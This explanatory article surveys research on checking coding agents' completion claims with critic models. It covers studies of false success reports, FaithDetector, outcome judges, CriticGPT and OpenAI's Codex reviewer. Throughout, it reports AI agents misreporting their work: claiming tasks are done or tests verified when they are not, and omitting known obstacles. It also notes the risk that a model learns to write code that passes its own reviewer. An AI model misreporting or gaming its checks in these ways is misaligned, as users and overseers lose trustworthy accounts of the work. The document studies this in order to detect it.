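# Using a second AI model to check a coding model's claim that its work is done

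## What a completion claim is and how a second model checks it

A coding agent is an AI model that works through a programming task in many steps. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and looks at the output until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The agent then sends the user a short message that typically lists the changes, mentions some tests and says the work is done. The statement that the work is done is called a completion claim. Because these claims are sometimes wrong, some developers run an automated check, called a verification pass, before anyone relies on them. Usually a second model does the check, or the same model does it in a fresh session, which is a new conversation where it can't see how the work was done. The model that did the work is called the author model, and a model that examines another model's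 work and reports faults in it is called a critic.

A software project keeps its code, with the history of every change, in a repository. A patch is a set of changes to existing code. A developer opens a pull request to have a patch reviewed before it enters the main code. Reviewers comment on the patch there and merge it if they are satisfied. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. The test oracle is whatever determines the correct output, such as a value the programmer wrote down or the behaviour of an older version.

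A passing test is evidence of little beyond the behaviour it exercises. A test runner can even exit with a success code after finding no tests to run, as Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

### Why the closing message matters so much

Many users hand a task to an agent and come back to a report instead of following each step. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the report has become the main account of what changed, both for developers and for later agents that pick up the work in a new session. These reports are often unreliable, since 37.24% of the 435 annotated for the paper contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

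Even a report with no false statements leaves a lot out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much. They wrote questions about the state of the work at four checkpoints in each of 37 repair tasks from real software projects, covering what had failed, which risks remained and what the agent had decided. The same model answered 4,799 of these questions, scoring 92.7% with the full record of the agent's actions and 52.0% with only the agent's reports. The researchers drew the questions from the record, so the full-record score was bound to be high and the reports-only score is the informative one. That score rose only to 57.1% at the last checkpoint of the 30 tasks in which the repair worked.

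Some of the omitted information is important. In one task on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent had noticed that with certain custom user models, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of logging them out. Its progress reports did not convey this.

### Two propositions in one claim

A completion claim combines two claims, that the report accurately describes what the agent did and that the work meets the request.

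A user asks for a function that decides whether two room bookings overlap, and adds that one booking may start at the moment another ends. The agent writes this:

```
def overlap(start_a, end_a, start_b, end_b):
    return start_a <= end_b and start_b <= end_a
```

Both comparisons should be "less than". With "less than or equal", a booking from 9 to 10 clashes with one from 10 to 11, even though the user explicitly allowed back-to-back bookings. The agent writes two tests, runs them, and reports "Done, all tests pass."

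| Two bookings | Right answer | Answer from the code | Did the agent test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 and 10 to 12 | clash | clash | yes |
| 9 to 10 and 13 to 14 | no clash | no clash | yes |
| 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 | no clash | clash | no |

"All tests pass" is true. The function is still wrong.

The same thing happens on real tasks. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task given to a model running in a harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. The task called for a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to pick out dates from log lines that also contain an internet address. The author model, MiniMax-M2.5, wrote its own tests, and the last run printed "39 passed, 0 failed", which was accurate. But the pattern found a date only when it came after the address, and the work failed the benchmark's tests.

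The report can also be false when the work is sound. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent created four new to-do files, as it was meant to, and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory held only 10. The agent had committed the new files to the repository, so only the count needed correcting.

A model can also report honestly that its work is unfinished, which is apparently not unusual. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their actions. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

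"Done" appears in the agent's report but describes the work, and researchers differ on when to count such a claim as false. *AgentSWE* counts a report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradict it, so a later failure on tests the agent never saw does not count against the report. By that rule, the booking agent's "Done" would not count as unsupported. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond what the records establish, and one of their categories covers claims that the code behaves a certain way under a condition it does not handle. The booking agent's "Done" would probably fall into that category, since the user had named the condition. Rates of false claims from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

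### The parts of a verification pass

The critic's inputs for a pass can include the user's request, the agent's report, the patch, the repository and the record of the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues always gave their critic the request and access to the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent had worked. In one condition they added only the agent's changes, and in another they added the changes and the agent's full record, including its reasoning.

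The critic's inputs determine what it can check. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built to check whether a report is true, takes the report and the record that preceded it and looks for statements that the record does not support. Given the booking agent's record, it would find that both tests ran and passed. A critic with the request and the code, but not the record, could find the wrong comparison but could not tell whether the agent had run the tests it mentioned.

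Records can mislead too. Jarmak recounts a practitioner's story of an agent that resumed an earlier attempt and inherited a nearly complete task list, though the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The agent ticked off the remaining items and declared the task complete without editing a file, a claim consistent with everything in its context. Jarmak acknowledges that this is an anecdote, but it shows the reason for her rule that a completion claim should lead to something a checker can inspect, such as the difference between the starting and final versions of the code.

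One option is to withhold the record altogether. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on software written by agents, would keep the author model's conversation and rationale from the checker and have it derive part of its evidence from the specification before seeing the product. A checker that has read "bookings clash if one starts before or when the other ends" in the author model's rationale might accept that as the rule. Zhang and colleagues address the same concern by instructing the critic, which reads the full record, not to trust the agent's reasoning.

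The critic at least reads the patch. With more access it can search the rest of the repository for code that depends on the change, and with still more it can run the program. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of agents that check their own work, defines a real check as obtaining external evidence about at least one requirement of the task after the candidate solution exists. Running a test, executing the program on a concrete input, or deliberately inspecting the finished file counts, but remarking that the solution "looks correct" does not. A narrow check, such as either of the booking agent's two tests, counts only for the property it covers.

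Zhang and colleagues instructed their critic to list the requirements with weights, test each one by running the actual product, and work out the expected answer independently from the specification. For the booking function, the critic would read the user's sentence about back-to-back bookings, decide that 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 should give "no clash", and call the function to check. The critic could write throwaway scripts in a temporary folder but had no permission to change the work itself. One reason for such a ban, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, is that a verifier that repairs the code becomes a second builder, with a builder's incentives, and then needs to be checked itself.

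The critic returns a verdict, preferably with evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the verdict is a small structured record with a done or not-done field, feedback for the agent, and a checklist that lists, for each requirement, the probe the critic ran and what the probe showed. If the critic cannot run the decisive check, it must mark the item as unverified.

The evidence matters because a critic can get the verdict right and the facts wrong, or the reverse. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdict labels that the models delivered were correct, yet sixteen responses misreported facts. In another experiment, on thirteen tasks, models that reported the facts correctly did not always reach the verdict that the task called for. So a person who reads only "approved" or "rejected" cannot tell whether the critic had a good reason.

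Finally, the harness must act on the verdict. It can accept the work, return it to the author model for repair, or pass it to a person. In Zhang and colleagues' standard design, an approval ends the pass. An objection goes back to the agent, and the harness accepts the agent's next delivery without another review, which saves time but leaves the repair unchecked. *Who Verifies the Builder?* reserves the final decision for a human, who approves in advance what the verifier must demonstrate and later judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

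Claude Code, a commercial coding tool, already has places to attach a check by a second model. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, it can automatically run a command, send a prompt to a model or start a separate agent when the main agent finishes responding or marks a task as completed. The command, model or agent can then return a decision.

In another run of the date-matching task, with a critic in place, MiniMax-M2.5 again tested its pattern and announced that it had saved it. The critic wrote a log line with the date in front of the address, ran the pattern on it, and got an empty result. It returned "not done", reporting that seven of eight checks were met and citing the failing line as evidence. The agent rewrote the pattern, and the new version passed the benchmark's tests.

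### How to count a critic's mistakes

Suppose the critic returns two findings about the booking function. It reports that the function wrongly treats bookings from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 as clashing, which is true. It also reports that the function gives a different answer if the later booking comes first, which is false, because swapping the bookings only swaps the two comparisons.

Recall is the share of real faults that a checker reports. The critic found the function's one real fault, so its recall is 1 out of 1. Precision is the share of the checker's reports that identify real faults, here 1 out of 2. The complaint about the order of the bookings is a false alarm, because the critic reported sound work as faulty. If the critic had only rerun the agent's two tests and approved the function, that would have been a false acceptance, which means passing faulty work as sound.

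Researchers also count whole patches, with one verdict for each. Suppose ten agents each write the booking function, and four of the versions contain the wrong comparison. If the critic rejects three of those four and two of the six sound ones, its recall is 3 out of 4 and its precision is 3 out of 5, with one false acceptance and two false alarms. Counting patches is more lenient in one respect, because a critic still gets credit for rejecting a faulty version when the problem it reports doesn't exist.

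Statistical labels such as "false positive" are confusing in this field because authors define "positive" differently. Some use it for a fault that the checker found, so a false positive is a false alarm. Others use it for an approval, so a false positive is a faulty patch that the checker approved.

### Reward models and benchmark graders

A reward model resembles a verification pass, but it is used in training. It scores many attempts by the author model, and the training procedure adjusts the author model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It doesn't decide whether to approve a particular user's patch. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who built OpenAI's code reviewer, found that an over-sensitive check is tolerable in training but drives users away from a deployed product.

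A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its grader measures whether each attempt succeeded, often by running tests that the agent never saw. Zhang and colleagues used such graders to find out whether their critics helped, and they told the critics to judge only the task's own requirements and never to hunt for the hidden tests. A grader for the booking task might test bookings from 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 and mark the function as failed. The user who asked for the function has no such grader, so the critic has to think of that case from the request alone.

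## False claims of completion and checking the report against the record

A false completion claim is an agent's statement that its work is done, or that part of it works, when the agent's own records or the software's actual state contradict or fail to support it. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a user complained that a server could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread its routine only after that, and found that it discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

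The discarded commands are a bug. If the agent had written that it had added the code but had not yet restarted the server, its report would have been accurate, but the code would have been just as broken. A report can also be false when there is no bug, as with the miscounted to-do files.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that serve simulated customers. In one of his examples, an agent announces a refund of $245 when no refund exists. Advani calls this kind of false claim a false success. An honest failure is a failed task that the agent admits to, as in his example of an agent that writes "I'm unable to apply that override."

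A false claim is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and the records rarely show whether the agent knew. Nothing in the database case suggests that the agent knew about the discarded commands before the user complained. Advani looked at the written reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success among the eight model families he compared. He found that the model tended to argue that an action should have succeeded instead of checking whether it had. That looks more like a bad inference than a lie, though reasoning text is weak evidence of what a model knows. Yang and colleagues avoid the question by calling such claims "unfaithful", which describes only how a claim relates to the record.

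### What users complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 repositories, covering September 2024 to April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to extract 29,896 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, then ran it again to remove those that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

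In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading the developer's intent (26.95%) were more common, and an episode could have more than one label. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an instruction, for example by failing to meet a condition and then reporting that it had met it. Misreporting occurred in a larger share of episodes from command-line sessions (26.66%) than from code editor sessions (20.36%).

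Complaints overall became rarer per user message over the period, while the share about misreporting rose. The rising share does not show that agents misreport more often, because misreporting complaints per message could still have stayed flat or fallen. When Tang and colleagues computed the trend separately for editor and command-line sessions, the rise in share was not statistically significant in either group. Some of the overall rise may come from the growing number of command-line sessions.

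The bigger limitation is that these are complaints, so they leave out cases where a developer never noticed the false claim or fixed the problem without reporting it.

### How often reports contain a false claim

Yang and colleagues measured the rate of unfaithful reports without relying on complaints. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, one of the two collections Tang and colleagues had used, and obtained one usable report from each of 435 sessions. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool output that preceded it, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as faithful if the records supported its full scope, under the conditions it mentioned and for the version of the code it described. It counted as unfaithful if there was evidence against it or if it made an identifiable assertion that went beyond the records. The lack of a test was not enough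 to label a claim unfaithful.

By this standard, 162 reports (the 37.24% mentioned earlier) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The complaints in the larger study cover about 3,600 episodes of misreporting, or 18 per 100 sessions, and a session can include many reports. The comparison is rough because the two samples contain different mixes of tools, but it suggests that users don't complain about most false claims.

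The 37% is probably an undercount for the reports the researchers read, because claims they could not resolve did not count as unfaithful. It is less clear whether the figure holds for other agents. Claude models wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat, according to Tang and colleagues, and the sessions come from developers who agreed to publish their logs between January and April 2026.

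### What the false claims are about

Yang and colleagues classified false claims using undisputed cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They started with 1,221 misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled, and ended with 339 claims they could classify. Two researchers coded these claims independently, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

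| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported all changes in place after updating one form, but other controls on the page still had the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" from output that showed only that a code checker had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without ruling out the others |
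| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version |

The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories.

In the largest group of overstated success claims (110), the work left out a required part. In another 71, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. In one of these, the agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page always explicitly requested 100 results, so the new default never applied. In the remaining 56, the agent treated a real edit or a narrow check as proof of some further result.

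These shares may not hold for false claims in general, because every case required a user to notice the problem and the agent to admit it. A broken page is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why the page now works, so overstated success could well make up less than 69% of the claims that nobody challenges.

### A push to the wrong branch and a test with a stand-in

One agent was updating a pull request from a contributor's fork, which is a personal copy of a repository. The pull request tracked a branch, a named line of changes, in that fork. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the push had created a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request had not changed.

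The user objected because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again, which did not help, and eventually found that it had been using the wrong repository. It pushed the commit to the fork and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to it. The agent had in fact done the merge, run the tests and made the first push, and a critic that read only the patch would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, the critic needed to compare the destination of the push with the branch that the pull request tracked.

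The second agent was rebuilding a plugin for OpenCode, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. It started the plugin in isolation with a mock client, a stand-in for the services OpenCode would normally provide, and startup took 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin "should start normally" and would not hang. The user tried it immediately, and it hung.

Yang and colleagues counted the claim as false despite the hedge "should" because the closing assurance went further than the hedge. They suggest that the agent, which already had the information it needed, should have reported the 19-millisecond start with a mock client and added that startup in OpenCode still had to be checked.

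Sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of three messages and 5.57 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Broken software annoys people even without a false report, so the false claims do not account for all of that difference.

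### FaithDetector

FaithDetector, the report checker from Yang and colleagues, runs on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Its input leaves out everything that came after the report, including the user's complaint.

The detector first picks out the claims it can check. In the plugin report, these would be that the standalone start succeeded in 19 milliseconds and that the plugin will start normally in OpenCode. Guided by the four categories, it then checks whether the record contains the result the agent reported, whether the evidence concerns the right file and version, whether it covers everything the agent promised, and whether anything isolates the cause the agent named. The test output supports the 19-millisecond claim, but the only evidence for the OpenCode claim is a test that did not involve OpenCode. For each claim, the detector returns a judgement of faithful or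 unfaithful, with the relevant excerpt, the evidence and a reason.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and records and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model could read and search the record but had no categories and no set format for its answer. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages imply that 484 were unfaithful and 1,872 faithful, which gives the counts in the lower half of the table.

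| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, among 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector had both higher precision and higher recall than the plain request, so its extra recall did not come just from flagging more claims. It also had a higher macro-F1, a score that balances precision and recall and averages the result over faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the plain request 80.42%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49 points for the difference.

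In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim and the plain request missed it. In another, the agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. That counts as a false alarm, although a stricter annotator might have agreed with the detector.

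The scores depend on labels written by the same team that designed the detector, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. They scored only whether each annotated claim received an alarm, so an accusation against any other sentence in the report would not count as a false alarm. The comparison can't show which part of the design helped, because the detector used both the categories and a claim-by-claim procedure. Yang and colleagues have not tested the detector on private company code.

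### Asking a model whether the task succeeded

Advani tested whether a checker can recognise a failed task when the agent claims success. He mainly used 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The agents used models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

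The agents failed 1,730 of these tasks. Advani sorted the failures by matching the last message against lists of phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. In a human check of 200 labels, 91.5% matched the human judgment.

False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and about 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the state independently, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because he had only one such setting and 15 cases from it. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Because the agents usually succeeded, false successes made up about 6% of all runs.

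False claims of success were much more common on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, where the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes. Advani analyzed only the two agent designs that ever recorded "fail". When these agents failed a task and recorded a status, the status was "success" 75.8% of the time. His counts also imply that about 71% of the successes they recorded were false (1,425 of 2,014). But the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all old now, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

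Advani then asked five models to judge tau2-bench runs and state their confidence. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. No judge did better, even when the prompt included the benchmark's own specification of the task.

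The judges relied heavily on what the agent wrote. They were much more inclined to judge a failed run complete when the agent sounded confident than when it admitted failure. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the three judges Advani measured. Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of some honest failures in a confident style, without changing the actions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

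Advani got better results using much simpler classifiers, trained on counts of words and two-word phrases in the agents' messages, with rarer phrases weighted more heavily. On tasks that weren't in the training data, the classifiers scored about 0.83. They took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a call to a judge.

There are good reasons to discount this advantage. By construction, every false success in the data contains a phrase from Advani's list, while a real success need not, so a classifier that recognised only those phrases would do better than chance. Phrase-matching is unlikely to explain the whole score, since Advani shows that hiding the 30 most important phrases barely changes it and that the classifier still works without the last message. The classifier also needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. Trained on airline tasks and tested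 on retail tasks, or the reverse, it scored between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly above the best judge.

Two of the paper's other comparisons are unfair to the judges. Advani reports that a reviewer who reads the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the judge's published precision and recall imply that nearly half the runs in its test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs would find only about 22% of the false successes. On AppWorld, the judges' best score was 0.54 against 0.95 for the classifier, but that test contained only false successes and honest failures. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would score about 0.5.

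### Why the two studies disagree

FaithDetector, which looks reliable, and Advani's judges, which look nearly useless, did different jobs. FaithDetector compares a claim with a record it can read, which usually contains the evidence. An outcome judge has to work out what the final database should contain and whether the agent's actions produced it. It can easily rely on the agent's own account of the result instead.

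The models were also very different, with GPT-6 Astra on one side and models at least a year old on the other. FaithDetector had to return evidence and a reason for each claim, while the judges had to return one true-or-false verdict on the whole run with a confidence number, and usually did so without writing any analysis. Lack of information about the task is a less likely explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.632 with the full specification. A strong model is also not enough by itself, since GPT-6 Astra missed about 40% of the unfaithful claims when it got only the plain request.

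Even a perfect comparison with the record would not catch the booking agent's claim that "all tests pass", so verification also needs to check the work itself.

### The laboratories' own measurements

AI companies have begun to measure false reports before they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often models make misleading statements in their final message on coding tasks, such as falsely claiming to have completed an action or verified something. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A simpler test gave models a task that called for a search, but the search tool did not work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as Astra.

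These ratios suggest real progress but do not measure how often dishonest reports occur in ordinary use. OpenAI chose coding tasks that tend to provoke such reports and ran the tests without the standard instructions that discourage them in its products.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave models prompts that assumed tools the models did not have. Mythos Preview avoided making things up in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out invented commands and results as if they had run them. An invented result can lead to a false claim of completion, but the test did not measure such claims directly.

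Newer models do not always report more honestly. The blogger thezvi, citing OpenAI's system card, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A detector that examines the claims in a report could miss such omissions, because the report contains no claim about the obstacle. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding a model in training only for making no false claims would similarly encourage it to leave things out.

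## How critic models are built, from reading one answer to exploring a repository

FaithDetector is given the evidence it needs, a report and a record to compare, while a critic that judges the work itself has to find the fault in the code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early critic of this kind, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained for the task. CriticGPT is long out of date, but it influenced the reviewer that OpenAI now ships with Codex.

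OpenAI built CriticGPT for the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, not for programmers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. If the raters overlook a bug, training rewards the buggy answer.

CriticGPT took a question and an answer as input and wrote a list of comments, each tied to a passage quoted from the answer. In one example, the question asked for a Python function that opens a file only if the file lies inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and correctly objected that files in a folder with a similar name would pass the check, as those in "/safedir_old" would. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the question had not asked for anything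 else.

### Training on planted bugs

To train a critic, someone has to tell good critiques from bad ones, which is hard when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. Raters may be unable to check an obscure complaint and may not notice problems a critique missed. Many answers also contain no serious fault.

To solve this, OpenAI had contractors insert one or more subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if reporting it in a code review. For the booking function, a contractor might change "less than" to "less than or equal" in a correct version and write that back-to-back bookings now clash. Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

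The same contractor then compared four critiques of the damaged code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor gave each critique an overall rating and scored it from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it named the planted bug, missed any severe problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented bug. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

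Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed more often without a known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse. But these bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, and CriticGPT learned to ignore many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

### Trading thoroughness against invented bugs

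A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also an invented one. Reinforcement learning led CriticGPT to make fewer comments, with higher precision but lower recall. OpenAI added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that adjusts the balance between precision and recall without retraining the model.

The procedure starts by writing the marker that opens a quotation, so the model has to pick a passage and comment on it. The model does this four times, producing four draft critiques, and the reward model selects the best two. The program then removes the end of each selected draft and adds another opening marker, which forces the model to find something else to criticise. It writes four continuations of each draft, and the cycle repeats until there have been four rounds. The first round gives 4 drafts and the other three give 8 each, so there are 28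 in total. The program chooses the draft with the highest value of

reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one draft about the booking function contains only the correct complaint about back-to-back bookings and has a reward score of 2.0. Another adds a nitpick and the false complaint about the order of the bookings, and has a reward score of 1.2. With a length bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the short draft scores higher, 2.1 to 1.5. With a bonus of 0.5, the long one scores higher, 2.7 to 2.5. For their main results, the researchers used a middle setting that gave four quoted passages on average. They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate round of training for each one.

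### How CriticGPT compared with people

OpenAI's contractors also wrote critiques without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each answer, and could run the code. Other contractors then rated critiques from people and models without knowing who had written them.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to three causes, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge of particular software libraries, and some bugs were hard to spot. They don't claim that the model would beat the best human reviewers.

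The more realistic test used bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and an earlier rater had caught. Here raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. The advantage was probably smaller because these bugs were easier for people to spot and less like the training data. Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports this as 63%.

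To test people and the critic together, the researchers gave contractors CriticGPT's comments to edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. Raters preferred the edited critiques to those people wrote alone in 60.4% of comparisons, about the same rate as for CriticGPT's unedited critiques.

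These results are preferences, and a preferred critique can still contain a false claim. Raters agreed much more often on whether a critique named a known bug than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks, so the bug-catching result is more reliable than the preference result.

CriticGPT also found problems in training answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called "flawless". When contractors re-examined answers in which it had reported a problem, they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters judged "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because the first group saw only answers that the critic had objected to.

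In another experiment, contractors had twenty minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming contest problem passed the tests, without running any code. CriticGPT's comments did not help them significantly. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to problems this hard, and a single critique apparently was not enough to find the bugs in the incorrect ones.

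CriticGPT's biggest limitation for checking whether coding work is done is that it was trained on short answers. They averaged fewer than 400 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly a screenful of code. CriticGPT also could not open other files, so it would not have noticed if a change broke something elsewhere in a project.

### The Codex reviewer

OpenAI's next reviewer works on whole projects. Trębacz, who had earlier devised CriticGPT's search procedure, and colleagues trained it as part of the Codex models of late 2025. Most previous attempts at automated code review gave a model only the patch and perhaps some surrounding lines, which is fast but leaves out how the change interacts with the rest of the code. If a patch renames a field that three other files still use, a critic needs those files to find the fault.

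With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, GPT-5 could test a suspicion instead of just reporting it. In a human evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5 found many important problems when given only the patch, but it also raised many false alarms. Repository access and code execution let it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and training specifically for code review improved it further.

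Even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs, so these evaluation results are uncertain. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalls dismissing its comments on her own code as wrong, then finding after an hour of investigation that they were right.

OpenAI chose precision over recall for the product, reasoning that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. Developers can shift this balance by instructing the product to report anything from only critical, certain faults to as many findings as possible.

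False alarms are less of a problem for a check used in training than for a deployed reviewer. The training check can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. OpenAI therefore treats the two as separate training problems. Using one verifier for both jobs could also make later review harder, because the author model might learn to satisfy it by writing overly cautious or stylised code.

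### OpenAI's figures for the Codex reviewer

OpenAI measured all the figures in this part itself. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer comments on human-written pull requests, so it is unclear whether it comments on Codex's more often.

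A code change is only a rough sign that the comment was right. Developers can accept a harmless suggestion to get a pull request merged, or ignore a real bug in code they plan to throw away. The seven-point gap could mean that comments on Codex's code are less accurate, or that people are less careful with code they didn't write.

OpenAI also varied the reviewer's inference budget, the amount of text it may generate. Checking can take less computation than writing, because writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while one failing case is enough to refute it. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the author model had used, the reviewer found a large share of the known serious bugs. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

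The known bugs came from comments that an earlier version of the reviewer had made and people had confirmed, so recall in this experiment means the share of those bugs that the new version found again. It leaves out bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed, so it would not rise if a larger budget helped the new version find some of them.

Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on Codex's code, which seems a little generous given the difference in code changes and the steeper fall in recall. They watch this comparison because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and it might learn to write code that gets past its own checks.

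### Critic designs in 2026

Coding products in 2026 use several kinds of critic, which differ most in what they read and what happens when they object.

| Design | Example | What the critic reads | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general reviewer | OpenAI's Codex review | The patch and the repository | Comments on the pull request |
| Specialists with an aggregator | Anthropic's Code Review | The patch and the repository | Ranked comments that never block a merge |
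| Critic in the agent's loop | Google's Jules | The patch and the agent's description of it | The agent revises before the user sees the code |
| Model from another company | GitHub's Rubber Duck | A plan, code or tests, with read access to the repository | The author model decides what to change |
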